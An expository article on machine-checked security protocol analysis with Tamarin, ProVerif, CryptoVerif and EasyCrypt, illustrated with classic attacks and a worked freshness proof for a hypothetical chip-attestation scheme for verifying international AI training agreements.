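# Checking composed security protocols with machine provers, and whether this could vet an AI verification design

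## What does it mean for a machine to check a protocol?

A security protocol is a set of rules by which two or more parties exchange messages to reach a security goal, such as keeping a card number private or letting a bank know which customer it is dealing with. *Formal Models and Techniques for Analyzing Security Protocols* (Cortier and Kremer, 2017) describes protocols as distributed programs that use cryptography. Each party runs its own part, and the parts interact only through messages. For example, a browser uses a protocol called TLS whenever it opens an https address. The basic cryptographic operations inside a protocol are called primitives. They include encryption, digital signatures (which show who wrote a message and that nobody has altered it since), and hash functions (which reduce data of any size to a short fingerprint).

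Since the early 1980s, researchers have described protocols as mathematical objects and looked for systematic ways to decide whether an attacker can break them. Much of that work now uses provers, which are software tools that prove or refute a security claim about a written model of a protocol. Well-known provers include Tamarin, ProVerif, CryptoVerif and EasyCrypt, and researchers usually apply them to internet and telephone standards. More recently, some researchers have proposed ways for rival states to verify each other's AI training using special chip features, activity records and re-run computations. Such an arrangement would also be a protocol, with many parts and at least one participant who may want to cheat, so it raises the same question of whether an attacker can break it.

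### How a protocol fails when its cryptography holds

*On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983) begins with a small example. Alice wants to send Bob a secret and get a receipt. She encrypts the secret with Bob's public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only Bob can decrypt, and writes both their names on the outside. Bob decrypts the secret, encrypts it again with the named sender's public key, and returns it as the receipt. Charlie, who controls the line, intercepts Alice's message, replaces her name with his own, and sends it on. Bob follows the protocol and sends Charlie the secret, encrypted with Charlie's public key. Charlie can then read it without having broken any encryption, because the protocol required Bob to decrypt Alice's message.

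The repair is to put the sender's name inside the encryption, where Charlie can't change it, and Dolev and Yao prove that this version is secure. They then try to improve it by adding another layer. Alice encrypts the secret for Bob, adds her name, and encrypts the whole thing for Bob again. Charlie can break this version by taking Bob's receipt, wrapping it up as a new secret of his own, and sending it to Alice. Her receipt returns it to him with one layer of her encryption removed. He does the same with what is left and reads the secret. The extra layer made the protocol weaker, which few people would guess from looking at it.

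The standard teaching case is a protocol that Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published in 1978. Two parties use it to convince each other of who they are. It relies on nonces, random numbers that a party makes up for one run only:

1. Alice sends Bob her name and a nonce, encrypted for Bob.
2. Bob sends back Alice's nonce together with one of his own, encrypted for Alice.
3. Alice returns Bob's nonce, encrypted for Bob.

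Only Bob can decrypt the first message, so when Alice sees her nonce again, she knows that Bob received it. Bob draws the same conclusion about Alice when his own nonce comes back. Gavin Lowe found the flaw after seventeen years, by Cortier and Kremer's count. Suppose Alice starts a run with Charlie, who is dishonest. Charlie decrypts her first message, encrypts it again for Bob and sends it on. Bob replies with both nonces, encrypted for Alice. Charlie can't read the reply, so he forwards it to Alice. She assumes the new nonce is Charlie's and sends it back encrypted for him. Charlie now has Bob's nonce and uses it to finish the run with Bob, who believes he has been talking to Alice. In Lowe's fix, Bob includes his name in the second message. Alice expects Charlie's name there, so she stops when she sees Bob's.

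Deployed systems have had flaws of this kind too. Cortier and Kremer describe how Armando and colleagues, while building a formal model of Google's single sign-on, found that a dishonest service provider could impersonate its users at another provider. The flaw has since been fixed. Basin and colleagues used automated tools to find weaknesses in ISO/IEC 9798, an international authentication standard, and the revised standard includes their amendments.

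### The network attacker

Charlie is what researchers call a network attacker, or Dolev–Yao attacker. He can read, drop, change and inject any message, but he cannot break the cryptographic primitives. *The Logic of Authentication Protocols* describes a network in which every message from one honest party to another has to pass through the attacker.

Dolev and Yao also made the attacker a legitimate user of the network. He may start conversations, and honest users may choose to start conversations with him. The dispute over Lowe's attack depends on this assumption. Paulson (2022), who knew Needham, recalls in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* that Needham was "jolly annoyed" by the finding. Needham and Schroeder had assumed an intruder who can copy, alter, replay and forge messages but has no identity of his own in the system. Such an intruder can't carry out Lowe's attack, because it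 requires Alice to start a run with him. Cortier and Kremer concede that it is debatable whether to call this an attack, but add that the 1978 assumption is no longer reasonable, now that computers run malware and people follow phishing links to malicious servers. That seems right, though it means that the description of the attacker changed between 1978 and Lowe's discovery while the protocol stayed the same.

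### What there is to claim

A prover also needs a definition of failure. Most claims are about traces, where a trace is one possible sequence of protocol steps and attacker actions. In Tamarin, a claim about all the traces of a model is called a lemma.

Secrecy is the easiest claim to state. It holds if the attacker doesn't learn the secret in any trace. In practice, the claim excludes traces in which he has obtained the keys of someone assumed to be honest. Whether it holds also depends on who makes it. *Property Specification*, a chapter of the manual for the Tamarin prover, gives an example in which Alice sends Bob a single message containing her name and a new nonce, encrypted for Bob. Alice can truthfully claim that the nonce is secret, since she made it, but Bob can't, because anyone can encrypt a message for him and put Alice's name in it. The nonce he receives may therefore be the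 attacker's own.

Authentication is harder to define because people mean different things by it. *A Hierarchy of Authentication Specifications* (Lowe, 1997) ranks these meanings by strength, and Tamarin's manual gives a template for each.

- *Aliveness* means that Bob has at some point run the protocol, with anybody at all.
- *Weak agreement* means that Bob has run it apparently with Alice.
- *Non-injective agreement* adds that Bob was playing the role Alice thinks he was playing, and that the two agree on the data.
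- *Injective agreement* adds that each of Alice's completed runs has a run of Bob's to itself, so that one run of Bob's can't serve for two of hers.

An analyst who checked only for aliveness would miss Lowe's attack. Bob, who is fooled, does have aliveness, because Alice really was running the protocol. But she was running it with Charlie, so Bob lacks even weak agreement.

Freshness is the claim that a message belongs to the current run and wasn't replayed from an earlier one. Injective agreement is the usual way to express it. Each run must include a new value, typically a nonce, or an attacker can replay genuine messages from an earlier run undetected.

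A few claims, which researchers call equivalence properties, can't be expressed in terms of single traces. To check them, a prover has to compare two whole systems. Tamarin's example is ballot privacy. If two voters swap their votes, the result is the same, and an observer should be unable to tell which of the two elections took place.

### Symbolic and computational models

Tamarin and ProVerif are symbolic provers, meaning they treat messages as formal terms and assume cryptography is unbreakable. Encrypting message *m* with key *k* gives the term enc(*m*, *k*), which can be decrypted only through a rule such as dec(enc(*m*, *k*), *k*) = *m*. Barbosa, Barthe and colleagues, in *SoK*, a survey of computer-aided cryptography, point out that an attacker in such a model needs the entire key, because the key has no smaller pieces to learn. This idealisation makes the search for attacks easy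 to automate, but it leaves some real attacks out of the model. Marcus, Nijsten and Westers (2025), in *Modelling Arbitrary Computations in the Symbolic Model using an Equational Theory*, note that a symbolic analysis will miss an attack that exploits a weakness in the encryption scheme itself, although they add that such attacks are often very hard to find by hand as well. *The Secrets Must Not Flow* (2025) adds that symbolic models also leave out side channels, such as what an attacker learns by timing a computation.

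The computational view is closer to how cryptographers think about security. Messages are strings of bits, primitives are algorithms that use randomness, and the attacker may run any algorithm within a limit on computing power. Knowing some bits of a key now helps him find the rest. He could always guess correctly, so security claims bound his chance of success. A scheme is (*t*, *ε*)-secure if every attacker who runs for time at most *t* succeeds with probability at most *ε*. A proof derives the bound for the protocol from assumptions about the primitives. These statements are stronger than symbolic ones, but Marcus and colleagues report that the tools offer very little automation, so people have to do much more of the work. CryptoVerif and EasyCrypt are computational provers.

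### Composed protocols

Real systems rarely consist of one protocol. As Barbosa and colleagues put it, primitives make up protocols, and protocols make up systems. A composed protocol is one whose parts run together and may share keys, state or messages. For example, when a user logs in to a website over TLS, the login is one exchange and the encrypted connection is another, and the user's safety depends on both and on how they fit together.

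Charlie defeats the Needham–Schroeder protocol by running it with Alice and with Bob at the same time and using each run to get what he needs for the other. When the two runs belong to different parts of a composed protocol, this is called a cross-protocol attack. Someone who has a proof for one part therefore needs to check which security notion and which attacker the proof assumed, and whether the surrounding system satisfies those assumptions.

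### Proof, attack trace, or no answer

The Tamarin manual describes three possible outcomes of a check. The prover may find a proof, which covers any number of parallel runs of the protocol. It may find an attack trace, a step-by-step counterexample that a person can read and try to reproduce. Or it may keep running until somebody stops it.

Better engineering will not eliminate the cases where a prover gives no answer. Dolev and Yao gave efficient algorithms that settle every case, but only for narrow families of protocols. *AutoTam* (2026) explains that the problem becomes undecidable in general once participants can generate new unique values, as they do in nearly every modern protocol. This means that no program can answer correctly for all protocols. Provers therefore rely on heuristics and human guidance. Some tools instead cap the number of runs, which makes the search finite but misses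 attacks on protocols that are secure up to the cap and insecure beyond it. When a prover gives no answer, the user has learned nothing about whether the protocol is secure.

A proof covers only the model, the claims and the attacker that somebody wrote down. Needham and Schroeder's attacker had no account in the system, so an analysis against him would have missed Lowe's attack. A claim can also be too weak, as aliveness is in Bob's case. The model may omit a feature of the real protocol, or contain a mistake that stops every run from finishing, which makes every claim about finished runs trivially true. (The examples in Tamarin's manual include a lemma that tests whether the protocol can complete.) Barbosa and colleagues warn that computer-aided proofs "are only as good as the statements being proven", that those statements can be hard even for experts to understand, and that the tools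 may have bugs. Attack traces need checking too. Marcus and colleagues describe approximations of cryptography that allow the attacker algebraic tricks that the real scheme doesn't, so a prover can report an attack that would never work.

### An example design

The rest of the argument needs something definite to test these ideas on. Take two states that have agreed on limits to AI training. The declaring state is the one whose AI work is under verification, and the inspecting state checks it. The example design has five parts:

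1. The declaring state's AI chips produce attestation evidence, which is a signed statement by the hardware about what it is and what software it runs.
2. The evidence travels to the inspecting state over a secure channel, an encrypted connection in the manner of TLS.
3. The declaring state signs commitments to its training data and to its checkpoints (saved copies of the model at points during training) and enters them in a log. A commitment is a short value that fixes the data without showing it, so that nobody can quietly swap the data later.
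4. Inspectors draw random segments of the training run, and a machine that both sides trust re-runs them from one checkpoint to the next.
5. The inspecting state issues a verdict: the declared training matches the evidence, or it doesn't.

The claims described above apply fairly directly to AI verification. The inspecting state wants agreement, meaning that the evidence comes from the chip it names and concerns the training run in the log. It also wants freshness, because the declaring state could otherwise reuse genuine evidence from last spring to hide a different run today. The declaring state wants secrecy for its data and its model. However, the attacker is the declaring state itself, which owns the chips, the building and much of the network, and is also a registered participant with valid keys. Needham and Schroeder assumed that participants are honest, which would exclude the party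 that the inspectors worry about.

This design is an illustration that no state has adopted. Its parts come from published proposals, except for the secure channel and the signed commitments, which are filled in from ordinary cryptographic practice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes data centres that keep a registry of their chips' activities, and a verifier who re-runs part of the declared work in a data centre that all parties trust. It calls the need for such a trusted data centre "a tall order". It also discusses chips that attest to their own location, and warns that anyone who extracted a chip's private key could fake that attestation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, covers chips that log traces of their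 own activity, partial re-execution, and small trusted clusters that both sides can physically secure. It notes that many of these technologies have not yet been built or stress-tested. It also finds limited clarity on how to combine the mechanisms so that each covers the others' weak points without opening new ones.

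## How do Tamarin and ProVerif search for attacks?

In the example design, a chip sends the inspecting state signed evidence about the software it runs, and the state needs to know that this evidence is current. To check this, the state would usually send the chip a new random number, called a challenge, and the chip would answer with a signed record of its software. Suppose that in version A of this protocol the chip signs only the record, while in version B it signs the challenge and the record together.

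Most readers will see that version A is broken, because the chip's answer doesn't depend on the challenge. We use it as an example because the protocol is small enough to follow by hand how the two main symbolic provers, Tamarin and ProVerif, search it for attacks, whereas a model of TLS would be too large.

### The protocol as Tamarin rules

In a Tamarin model, equations define what anyone can do with a message. The equation for signatures is verify(sign(*m*, *k*), *m*, pk(*k*)) = true, where *k* is a private key and pk(*k*) is the matching public key. Cremers, Jacomme and Lukert explain in *Subterm-based proof techniques for improving the automation and scope of security protocol analysis* that the only equalities in a model are those that follow from its equations. No equation yields a signature without the private key, so nobody in this model can forge one. A function with no equations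 behaves like an ideal hash function.

The protocol itself is a set of rules that rewrite the state of the system. The state consists of facts, which Cremers (2023), in *Modeling in Tamarin*, compares to "sticky notes on the fridge". At the start there are none. Each rule takes down the facts on its left and puts up the facts on its right. The state can hold several copies of the same fact, so the technical name for this is multiset rewriting. Version A needs four rules:

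```
rule Make_chip:
  [ Fr(~sk) ]
  -->
  [ !Chip($C, ~sk), !Key($C, pk(~sk)), Out(pk(~sk)) ]

rule Challenge:
  [ Fr(~n) ]
  -->
  [ Waiting($C, ~n), Out(~n) ]

rule Attest:
  [ !Chip($C, sk), In(<n, m>) ]
  --[ Signed($C, n, m) ]->
  [ Out(<m, sign(m, sk)>) ]

rule Accept:
  [ Waiting($C, n), !Key($C, pk(sk)), In(<m, sign(m, sk)>) ]
  --[ Accepted($C, n, m) ]->
  [ ]
```

`Fr` supplies a fresh value, such as a key or a challenge, that has never occurred before. `Out` sends a message to the network, which the attacker controls, and `In` receives one from it. `$C` is the public name of a chip. An exclamation mark makes a fact persistent, so rules can use it any number of times, and a chip keeps its key permanently. `Waiting`, which has no exclamation mark, is a linear fact. The `Accept` rule uses it up, so the inspector accepts at most one answer to each challenge.

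In the `Attest` rule, the software record *m* comes from the network along with the challenge. The declaring state decides what its chips run, so the attacker should be able to choose *m*. An honest chip signs only a record of what it is running at that moment.

The labels in the middle of the last two rules are called action facts. They change nothing in the protocol. They leave a mark in the trace, so that lemmas have something to refer to. The freshness lemma is:

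```
lemma fresh_evidence:
  "All C n m #i. Accepted(C, n, m) @ #i
     ==> (Ex #j. Signed(C, n, m) @ #j & #j < #i)"
```

This is first-order logic over messages and time points. `All` means "for all", `Ex` means "there exists", and `@ #i` means "at time *i*". The formula means that whenever the inspector accepts record *m* from chip *C* for challenge *n*, that chip signed *m* in answer to *n* at an earlier time. The challenge didn't exist until the inspector created it, so the chip must have signed after the inspector asked.

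Version A violates the lemma with this trace:

1. The attacker sends the chip a challenge *x* of his own while it is running permitted software *m*. The chip signs *m*, which leaves the label Signed(*C*, *x*, *m*), and the attacker keeps the answer.
2. Later the inspector sends a new challenge *n*. By now the chip may be running something else, and the attacker doesn't pass the challenge on.
3. The attacker sends the inspector the old answer. The signature is genuine, so the inspector accepts it, which leaves the label Accepted(*C*, *n*, *m*).

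The trace contains no Signed(*C*, *n*, *m*). Version B fixes the flaw by replacing version A's sign(*m*, *sk*) with sign(<*n*, *m*>, *sk*) in both the `Attest` and `Accept` rules.

### The backward search

To check a lemma, Tamarin negates it and searches backwards from the supposed violation, which here is a trace with Accepted(*C*, *n*, *m*) at some time *i* and no earlier Signed(*C*, *n*, *m*). It treats this violation as a set of constraints and derives what else must have happened.

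Only the `Accept` rule leaves the label `Accepted`, so that rule must have run, and each fact on its left must have a source. `Waiting` comes from a `Challenge` step and the public key from a `Make_chip` step. The signed record still needs a source. In Cremers's summary, an attacker who knows a message has picked it up in plain form, built it from parts he knows, or extracted it from something a protocol rule sent. To build sign(*m*, *sk*) he would need *sk*, which no rule sends, so Tamarin closes that branch as a contradiction. In the other branch, the signature came from an `Attest` step, which must have received some challenge *x*. Nothing requires *x* to equal *n*, and the attacker can make up any *x*. Every fact now has a source and no constraint remains, so the result is a complete attack, the replay above.

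The search on version B is the same until the last step, where the attacker now needs sign(<*n*, *m*>, *sk*). An `Attest` step sends that signature only if the step itself received *n*, so the trace must contain Signed(*C*, *n*, *m*) before time *i*, which the negated lemma rules out. Both branches end in contradiction, so no violation exists.

This argument doesn't depend on the number of chips, inspectors or runs. Tamarin adds a step to the picture only when some fact needs a source. The partial picture represents every trace that contains those steps, however many other runs occur, so a finite search can cover an unbounded number of sessions.

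Cremers recommends two checks on a model. The first is to confirm that the protocol can complete, which here means that the inspector can accept something. The second is to break the protocol on purpose and see whether the prover finds the attack. Version A serves as the broken protocol for version B, so if the prover had passed version A too, the model would be at fault.

An analyst can also add a compromise rule, a line that hands the attacker a key or a component to see which claims survive:

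```
rule Leak_key:
  [ !Chip($C, sk) ] --[ Leaked($C) ]-> [ Out(sk) ]
```

With this rule the attacker can build signatures himself, so version B fails too. It passes again if the lemma ends with "or someone leaked the key of *C*". This weaker lemma is still useful because it implies that a key from one chip can't be used to fake another chip's evidence. However, the declaring state holds the chips, so the inspecting state needs some other reason to believe that nobody has extracted the key.

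### The same protocol in ProVerif

ProVerif's input looks more like a program. Its language is a dialect of the applied pi calculus, a small formal language for processes that run side by side and send each other messages over channels. This is version A:

```
free c: channel.
type skey.  type pkey.
fun pk(skey): pkey.
fun sign(bitstring, skey): bitstring.
reduc forall m: bitstring, k: skey;
  checksign(sign(m, k), pk(k)) = m.
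```

event Signed(pkey, bitstring, bitstring).
event Accepted(pkey, bitstring, bitstring).

query p: pkey, n: bitstring, m: bitstring;
  event(Accepted(p, n, m)) ==> event(Signed(p, n, m)).

let Chip(sk: skey) =
  in(c, (n: bitstring, m: bitstring));
  event Signed(pk(sk), n, m);
  out(c, sign(m, sk)).

let Inspector(p: pkey) =
  new n: bitstring;
  out(c, n);
  in(c, s: bitstring);
  let m = checksign(s, p) in
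  event Accepted(p, n, m).

process
  new sk: skey; out(c, pk(sk));
  ( !Chip(sk) | !Inspector(pk(sk)) )
```

In ProVerif, `new` creates a fresh value, the vertical bar runs two processes side by side, and `!` starts any number of copies of a process. Events serve the same purpose as Tamarin's action facts. The query is the same freshness claim written as a correspondence, meaning that if one event has happened, another happened before it. For version B, the chip signs `(n, m)`, and the inspector checks that the first half of what it gets back is its own challenge.

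ProVerif translates the processes into Horn clauses, which are statements of the form "if all of these hold, then so does that". The main ingredient is att(*M*), meaning that the attacker may have the message *M*. Leaving out a few that don't matter here, the clauses for version A are:

```
att(x) ∧ att(m) ∧ Signed(pk(sk), x, m)  →  att(sign(m, sk))
att(sign(m, sk))                        →  Accepted(pk(sk), n, m)
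att(m) ∧ att(k)                         →  att(sign(m, k))
```

The first line describes the chip, which signs any record the attacker gets it to run. The second line describes the inspector, and the third describes the attacker's ability to sign with keys he has.

ProVerif then combines clauses by resolution. Where the conclusion of one clause matches a condition of another, it merges them into a new clause. The chip's clause and the inspector's clause merge into:

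```
att(x) ∧ att(m) ∧ Signed(pk(sk), x, m)  →  Accepted(pk(sk), n, m)
```

So the inspector can accept *m* for challenge *n* when the chip signed *m* for some unrelated *x*, and the query fails. In version B, the same merger gives a clause whose conditions include Signed(pk(*sk*), *n*, *m*). The attacker can't use his own signing clause because he never has *sk*. The inspector can therefore accept *m* for *n* only if the chip signed *m* for *n*, so the query holds. *Automatic Verification of Correspondences for Security Protocols* (Blanchet, 2008) introduced this fully automatic way to check correspondences for any number of sessions, extending a method that could only prove secrecy.

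If ProVerif merged clauses by resolution in every possible way, it would never finish, because a condition such as att(*x*), where *x* can be any message, matches the conclusion of every clause about what the attacker may have. Blanchet (2022) explains in *The security protocol verifier ProVerif and its major recent improvements* that ProVerif avoids resolution on such conditions and continues until no new clauses appear. He reports that, in practice, it verifies small examples in under a tenth of a second and complex ones in a few minutes.

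### False attacks

The translation into clauses loses information because ProVerif can apply a clause any number of times, even if it represents a step that happens only once. Cheval, Cortier and Turuani give an example in *A little more conversation, a little less action, a lot more satisfaction*. Alice sends a secret *s*, encrypted with a pair of keys (*k1*, *k2*). She also sends *k1* and *k2*, each encrypted with a further key *k*. Bob will decrypt one message under *k* for anybody, then stop. The attacker can therefore get *k1* or *k2* but not both, and *s* is safe. But Bob's clause, att(enc(*x*, *k*)) → att(*x*), doesn't record that he has already answered, so ProVerif uses it twice and derives *s*.

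When ProVerif derives a violation of a claim, it tries to rebuild the derivation as a real run of the processes. If that works, the claim is false and the user gets an attack. If not, the derivation may be a false attack, and ProVerif reports that the claim cannot be proved, an answer Blanchet (2016) describes as "I don't know" in *Modeling and Verifying Security Protocols with the Applied Pi Calculus and ProVerif*. The clauses give the attacker more than he really has, so ProVerif may fail to prove a true claim, but any proof it finds also holds for the real protocol.

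An AI verification design could easily run into this, for example with chips that sign once per start-up or inspection tokens that work once. Tamarin's linear facts cover such cases directly. In ProVerif, the user can mark Bob's input as `[precise]`, which prevents the prover from treating a single receiving step as having received two different messages. The derivation of *s* depends on that, so it disappears. Cheval, Cortier and Turuani change the query instead, so that ProVerif proves that either *s* is secret or Bob's single step happened twice. Since that step can't happen twice, *s* must be secret.

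### State, lemmas and induction

Counters, logs and key stores change over time. In Tamarin, a linear fact can serve as a memory cell: a rule takes down Counter(5) and puts up Counter(6). ProVerif has no variables that change, so users keep the current value on a private channel that the attacker can't reach:

```
out(cell, 0) | !( in(cell, i: nat); ... ; out(cell, i + 1) )
```

A process reads the value by taking it off the channel, and no other process can read it until a new value is put back. The process models a memory cell correctly, but when ProVerif translates it into Horn clauses, the old values are never removed, which leads to false attacks.

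Blanchet, Cheval and Cortier, in *ProVerif with Lemmas, Induction, Fast Subsumption, and Much More*, added several features that help, including lemmas, axioms and restrictions. A lemma is a claim that ProVerif first proves and then uses in later proofs. An axiom is a claim that it uses without proof. A restriction makes ProVerif ignore all traces that break some condition. Anyone who reviews somebody else's model should probably read the axioms and restrictions first, because a wrong axiom can make a false claim provable, and a restriction that is too broad can exclude an attack along with the traces it was meant to exclude.

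A restriction can also be safe. In *Automated formal analysis of Signal's Double Ratchet*, Cheval, Jacomme and Richards (2026) needed a table of keys from which honest parties delete each key after using it, but ProVerif's tables don't allow deletion. They instead let the parties look up the same key repeatedly, then restricted the analysis to traces where each key is looked up at most once. They justified this by proving separately that no key enters the table twice.

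Induction deals with loops. Take the claim that the cell above always holds a natural number. The value *i* + 1 came from *i*, which came from the value before it, and so on. ProVerif doesn't follow this chain because it would never stop, so without induction it can't prove even this simple claim. With induction, it can assume the claim for every strictly earlier moment of the trace, and then only has to show that if *i* is a natural number, so is *i* + 1.

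### When the search does not end

A search may never end because there are infinitely many things an attacker might learn. According to Blanchet's 2016 survey, this is because the attacker can build messages of any size and the protocol can run any number of times. With a fixed number of runs, determining whether a protocol is insecure is NP-complete, which is hard but solvable. Without that limit, the problem is undecidable. For example, each run of a protocol could carry out one step of a computer program and pass the program's state to the next run in an encrypted message. If the program halts, its last step publishes a secret. Determining whether the secret is safe then requires determining whether the program ever halts, which no general method can do.

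In Tamarin, several constraint-solving steps are usually possible at any point, and heuristics choose among them. The choice affects how long the search takes and whether it ends, but not the answer it gives if it ends. If a search gets stuck, the user can pick steps by hand in the interactive mode or write an oracle, a small program that overrides the heuristics.

The most common remedy in large models is the helper lemma, such as "no two sessions ever have the same key", which the prover can use to cut off many branches at once. Writing these lemmas takes skill and a lot of time. *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (Cremers, Dax and Naska, 2024) models a device attestation standard called SPDM with 71 rules and 42 lemmas. Cheval, Jacomme and Richards needed several person-months and more than 30 separate facts about the state of their protocol before ProVerif could finish on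 its own. ProVerif then took 40 minutes to prove their hardest claim. When they added encrypted message headers, an optional feature, ProVerif ran out of memory on the same claim. It succeeded only after they removed one of the attacker's powers, and even then it needed about 22 hours and 38 GB of memory. This result is weaker than the one they wanted, but a reader who saw only the word "proved" wouldn't know that.

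Data that grows without limit makes the search harder still. The log in the example design gets longer with every entry, and Cremers, Jacomme and Lukert point out that counters, trees and blockchains share this feature. They describe a chain in which each value is the hash of the one before. A person can easily see that no value repeats, because the chain keeps growing, but Tamarin could not express that one term is contained in another. They added this relation, which cut the size and running time of some existing proofs by up to a factor of 30.

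### Privacy claims

Suppose the inspecting state's verdict, "pass" or "fail", has to stay confidential. The designers want an attacker to be unable to distinguish a system in which the verdict is "pass" from one in which it is "fail". This is an equivalence claim, like ballot privacy. Secrecy in the usual sense doesn't help here, because the attacker knows both words from the start.

ProVerif checks such claims by running two versions of a process in step, where the versions differ only in some of their terms. This is called diff-equivalence, and Tamarin later adopted the same idea. The test is stricter than necessary, because two systems that look the same from outside can fail it if they take different steps inside. DeepSec, another prover, checks a more flexible notion called trace equivalence. It always terminates if the machine has enough memory, but it handles only a fixed number of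 sessions.

### Weak primitives

The equations in a symbolic model determine what counts as perfect cryptography, and the textbook equations make some real primitives look more secure than they are. Cremers lists several refinements that bring Tamarin models closer to how real primitives behave.

In a Diffie–Hellman exchange, two parties send each other *g^x* and *g^y* and both compute the shared secret *g^xy*. The usual equations for modelling this fit a group of prime order, but the popular curve X25519 doesn't use one. Cheval, Jacomme and Richards note that anyone can easily turn an X25519 public key into a different one that gives the same shared secret with any honest party. A model with the usual equations can't represent this, so its proofs don't rule out attacks that use it.

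With some signature schemes, an attacker who sees a signature can make a new key pair under which the same signature is also valid. The standard definition of a secure signature doesn't rule this out. If the declaring state could register keys it made itself in the example above, it might pass off one chip's evidence as another's, even in version B. Putting the chip's public key inside the signed data would prevent that. With some hash functions, anyone who knows a message's hash and length can compute the hash of a longer message that begins with it, without knowing the message. This weakness is called length extension. In key encapsulation, one party uses another's public key to produce a shared secret and a ciphertext that carries it. Simple models tie each shared secret to one public key and one ciphertext, but real schemes don't always do so when the attacker chooses the keys.

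A refined model gives the attacker these extra moves as rules or equations, and the prover searches as before. Each refinement covers an already known weakness, and some known weaknesses still can't be expressed this way. Cremers mentions that Tamarin misses a published attack on the MQV key exchange because of its limits on equations.

### Choosing between them

Tamarin suits protocols with a lot of changing state, or with algebra that ProVerif can't express. ProVerif doesn't support associative operations, so it can't handle exclusive-or and only partly covers Diffie–Hellman. Any attack Tamarin reports is a real attack on the model it is given. ProVerif is usually faster and needs less help from the user. *A Sound Translation from Tamarin to ProVerif* (Morio, Ivanov and Künnemann, 2026) compares the two tools on the same claims, and ProVerif was faster in 316 of the 344 cases where both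 reached an answer.

Most people seem to choose ProVerif over Tamarin. Tudorache, Kurtev and van den Brand (2026), in *Bridging Theory and Practice*, reviewed 53 studies from 2022 to 2025 and found that only about 27% used Tamarin. ProVerif's lead was larger for privacy, which they attribute to its automation, documentation and long support for equivalence claims. Among the properties checked, authentication came up 38 times and accountability only seven, perhaps because accountability requires a model of how the parties produce evidence and how a judge evaluates it. An AI verification design consists largely of producing and evaluating evidence, so its modellers will find few examples to copy despite the tools' popularity.

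Analysts can use several provers on one model by writing it in SAPIC+, a process language similar to ProVerif's but with built-in state. Its translator turns the model into input for Tamarin, ProVerif and DeepSec. An analyst can get a quick answer from ProVerif, switch to Tamarin if ProVerif reports a false attack, and use DeepSec to check privacy over a few sessions. Because Tamarin and ProVerif search in such different ways, agreement between them also gives some protection against bugs in either tool, but not against a mistake in the model they share.

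## How do CryptoVerif and EasyCrypt bound an attacker's chances?

Tamarin and ProVerif assume that each new challenge in version B is unique, so their models don't state how long it is. A real challenge is a string of random bits, and a two-bit challenge would have only four possible values. The declaring state could collect a signed answer to each while its chips ran permitted software, and then run any software it liked. Both provers would still report that version B is secure. The computational provers, CryptoVerif and EasyCrypt, put an upper limit on the attacker's chance of success that depends on the length of the challenge.

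### Games, advantages and reductions

In cryptography, a game is an experiment between an attacker and a challenger, with a rule for who wins. In the standard game for signatures, the challenger makes a key pair, gives the attacker the public key, and signs any message the attacker sends. The attacker wins if he produces a valid signature on a message that the challenger never signed. His advantage is the probability that he wins. *Digital Signatures*, a set of university lecture notes, defines a scheme's advantage as the best attacker's probability of winning within fixed limits on resources, such as running time and the number of signatures he may ask for. Without such limits, an attacker could try every possible key.

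In other games, the attacker has to tell two situations apart. For example, the challenger encrypts either the attacker's messages or strings of zeros of the same length, and the attacker guesses which. He would be right half the time by guessing at random, so his advantage measures how much better than that he does.

Nobody can prove outright that signatures in a practical scheme are hard to forge. Cryptographers assume they are, and use a reduction to show that the protocol must then be hard to attack too. A reduction is a program that turns any attack on the protocol into an attack on the signature scheme. It runs the attacker inside a simulation of the protocol and uses the attacker's output to forge a signature.

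Most proofs need several steps, which cryptographers arrange as a chain of games. The chain starts with the real protocol, and each later game changes one thing. The proof bounds how much each change can affect the attacker's chance of winning. In the last game, the attacker obviously can't win, so the chance of winning against the real protocol is at most the sum of these bounds.

### Version B as a chain of games

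Suppose there are *N* chips and each challenge has *n* random bits. Let *q* be the number of challenges the inspector issues plus the number the chips answer. The answers are counted separately because the attacker can also send challenges to the chips.

The freshness claim must also require that the chip signed after the inspector issued the challenge. The Tamarin lemma didn't need this condition because symbolic challenges never repeat, but a real challenge is a string of bits that may have appeared before. The attacker wins if the inspector accepts a record from a chip that has not signed this challenge and record since the inspector issued the challenge.

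Game 0 is the real protocol. Game 1 is the same, except that it stops if the inspector draws a challenge that she has already issued or that a chip has already answered. A new challenge matches any particular earlier value with probability 1/2^*n*, whoever chose the earlier value. There are *q*(*q*−1)/2 pairs of challenges, so the probability that the game stops is at most *q*(*q*−1)/2^(*n*+1), and the attacker's chances in the two games differ by at most this amount.

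In Game 2, the inspector also has a list of everything each chip has signed, and she rejects any signature on a challenge and record not on that chip's list. A real inspector has no such list, which exists only for the proof. Games 1 and 2 differ only if the attacker presents a valid signature on something the chip never signed, which is a forgery.

The reduction bounds the probability of a forgery as follows:

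1. It receives a public key from the challenger in the signature game and assigns it to one of the *N* chips, chosen at random.
2. It makes key pairs for the other chips itself.
3. It runs the attacker and answers for all the chips, asking the challenger whenever it needs a signature from the chosen one.
4. If the attacker forges a signature of the chosen chip, the reduction hands it to the challenger and wins.

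The attacker can't tell which chip the reduction chose, so a forgery is for that chip with probability 1/*N*. The probability of a forgery for any chip is therefore at most *N* times the advantage of forging a signature under one key.

Nobody can win Game 2. If the inspector accepts, the chip must have signed that challenge and record at some time, and it can't have done so before she issued the challenge, because the game would have stopped. Adding up the costs gives the bound for the real protocol:

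```
Pr[attacker wins] ≤ q(q−1)/2^(n+1) + N · Adv(forging one signature)
```

Version A fails at the end of the chain, in Game 2. Its chips sign only the record, so the attacker wins by replaying an old entry from the list, which the inspector accepts.

If 100,000 chips each answer one challenge a second, they reach *q* = 2^40, about a trillion, in roughly four months. With 256-bit challenges, the collision term *q*(*q*−1)/2^(*n*+1) is then about 2^−177, which is negligible. With 64-bit challenges it is about 2^15, or 32,768, which gives no guarantee because a probability can never exceed 1.

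A useless bound doesn't mean an attack exists. An old answer only helps against the chip that signed it, so a more careful proof would count repeats separately for each chip. This would lower the bound to about a third for the 100,000 chips, which is still far too high for an inspector to rely on. If all the challenges went to a single chip, an attacker who had stored 2^39 of its answers and then received 2^39 new challenges should expect to have an answer ready for about 16,000 of them.

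The forgery term depends on the signature scheme. If the best forger had an advantage of 2^−128 against one key, the term for 100,000 chips would be about 2^−111. The actual danger may be lower, because the factor *N* arises only from the reduction having to guess a chip.

A symbolic prover can't represent any of this. Its terms have no length, so the models for 64 and 256 bits are identical.

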